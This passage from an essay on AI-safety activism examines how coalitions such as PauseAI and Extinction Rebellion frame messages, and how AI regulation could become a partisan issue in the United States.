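Extinction Rebellion UK's account of the London march could cause similar trouble. The volunteer who wrote it invites readers to another march, for the Together Alliance, and links the control of AI to climate, racial and migrant justice. Many of Extinction Rebellion's supporters would expect that, but a Reform voter who wants strong laws on AI might decide the campaign is not for people like him. Nobody has tested whether conservatives see such articles or mind them.

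Tailoring messages is safer for a coalition when they differ only in emphasis. The promises in PauseAI's and Pull the Plug's leaflets did not contradict each other, except on the assemblies and the pause. The joint statement listed both openly.

### How a single message could break a coalition

A broad message can't mention every partner's concern in one sentence. The best evidence that partners object to being left out is the reply to the 2023 letter. The researchers who replied wanted stricter rules for AI companies, yet they attacked the letter for giving what they considered the wrong reason, even though it also asked for restraint. This example may exaggerate the danger, since academics who have studied a subject for years probably care more about the reason for a policy than most members of a union or a parents' group do.

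Leaving extinction out carries a different risk. According to PauseAI UK's review, groups often benefit in the short term from watering down their message, and having the demand in the group's name protects against this. A coalition whose message never mentions extinction could grow quickly and then settle for parental controls or cheaper electricity.

Partners may also stay in a coalition but do less for it. A group whose concern is missing from the poster can leave its name on the statement but not write to its members. This would be hard to detect from outside, and it could matter more than a public quarrel. A coalition could check for it by giving each partner a separate sign-up link, as PauseAI effectively did in London, and comparing how many people each partner brings with and without its concern on the poster.

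### If one party adopts the issue

American campaigners fear that AI will come to divide Republicans and Democrats sharply, as climate change has. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that the movement must avoid this "at all costs". His group welcomes people with any concern about AI as long as they support the group's proposed solutions, and it tries to use messages that suit both parties.

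The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula (2021) argue that Republican voters became sceptical about climate change partly in response to Democratic politicians, who appeared often in news coverage of the subject. If they are right, a prominent supporter can divide the public over a neutrally worded message that would otherwise have appealed to both parties. That fits the evidence that people of different parties respond alike to an argument but differently to a party's endorsement.

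The signs are mixed on whether AI regulation will divide the parties. Democrats are already much more likely than Republicans to say that the government does too little to regulate AI, and Trump has dismissed calls for more rules. But Republican senators voted to remove the moratorium on state AI laws, Bannon signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, and Republicans campaigned against data centres in 2026.

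Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, so they will probably be the lead sponsors of the next serious AI bills. Republicans could then hear a campaign's demand mainly from Democrats, even if the campaign has used the same neutral wording with both parties. Recruiting a Republican to introduce the bill jointly with a Democrat, as Blackburn and Cantwell did with their amendment, might do more to prevent this than more message testing.
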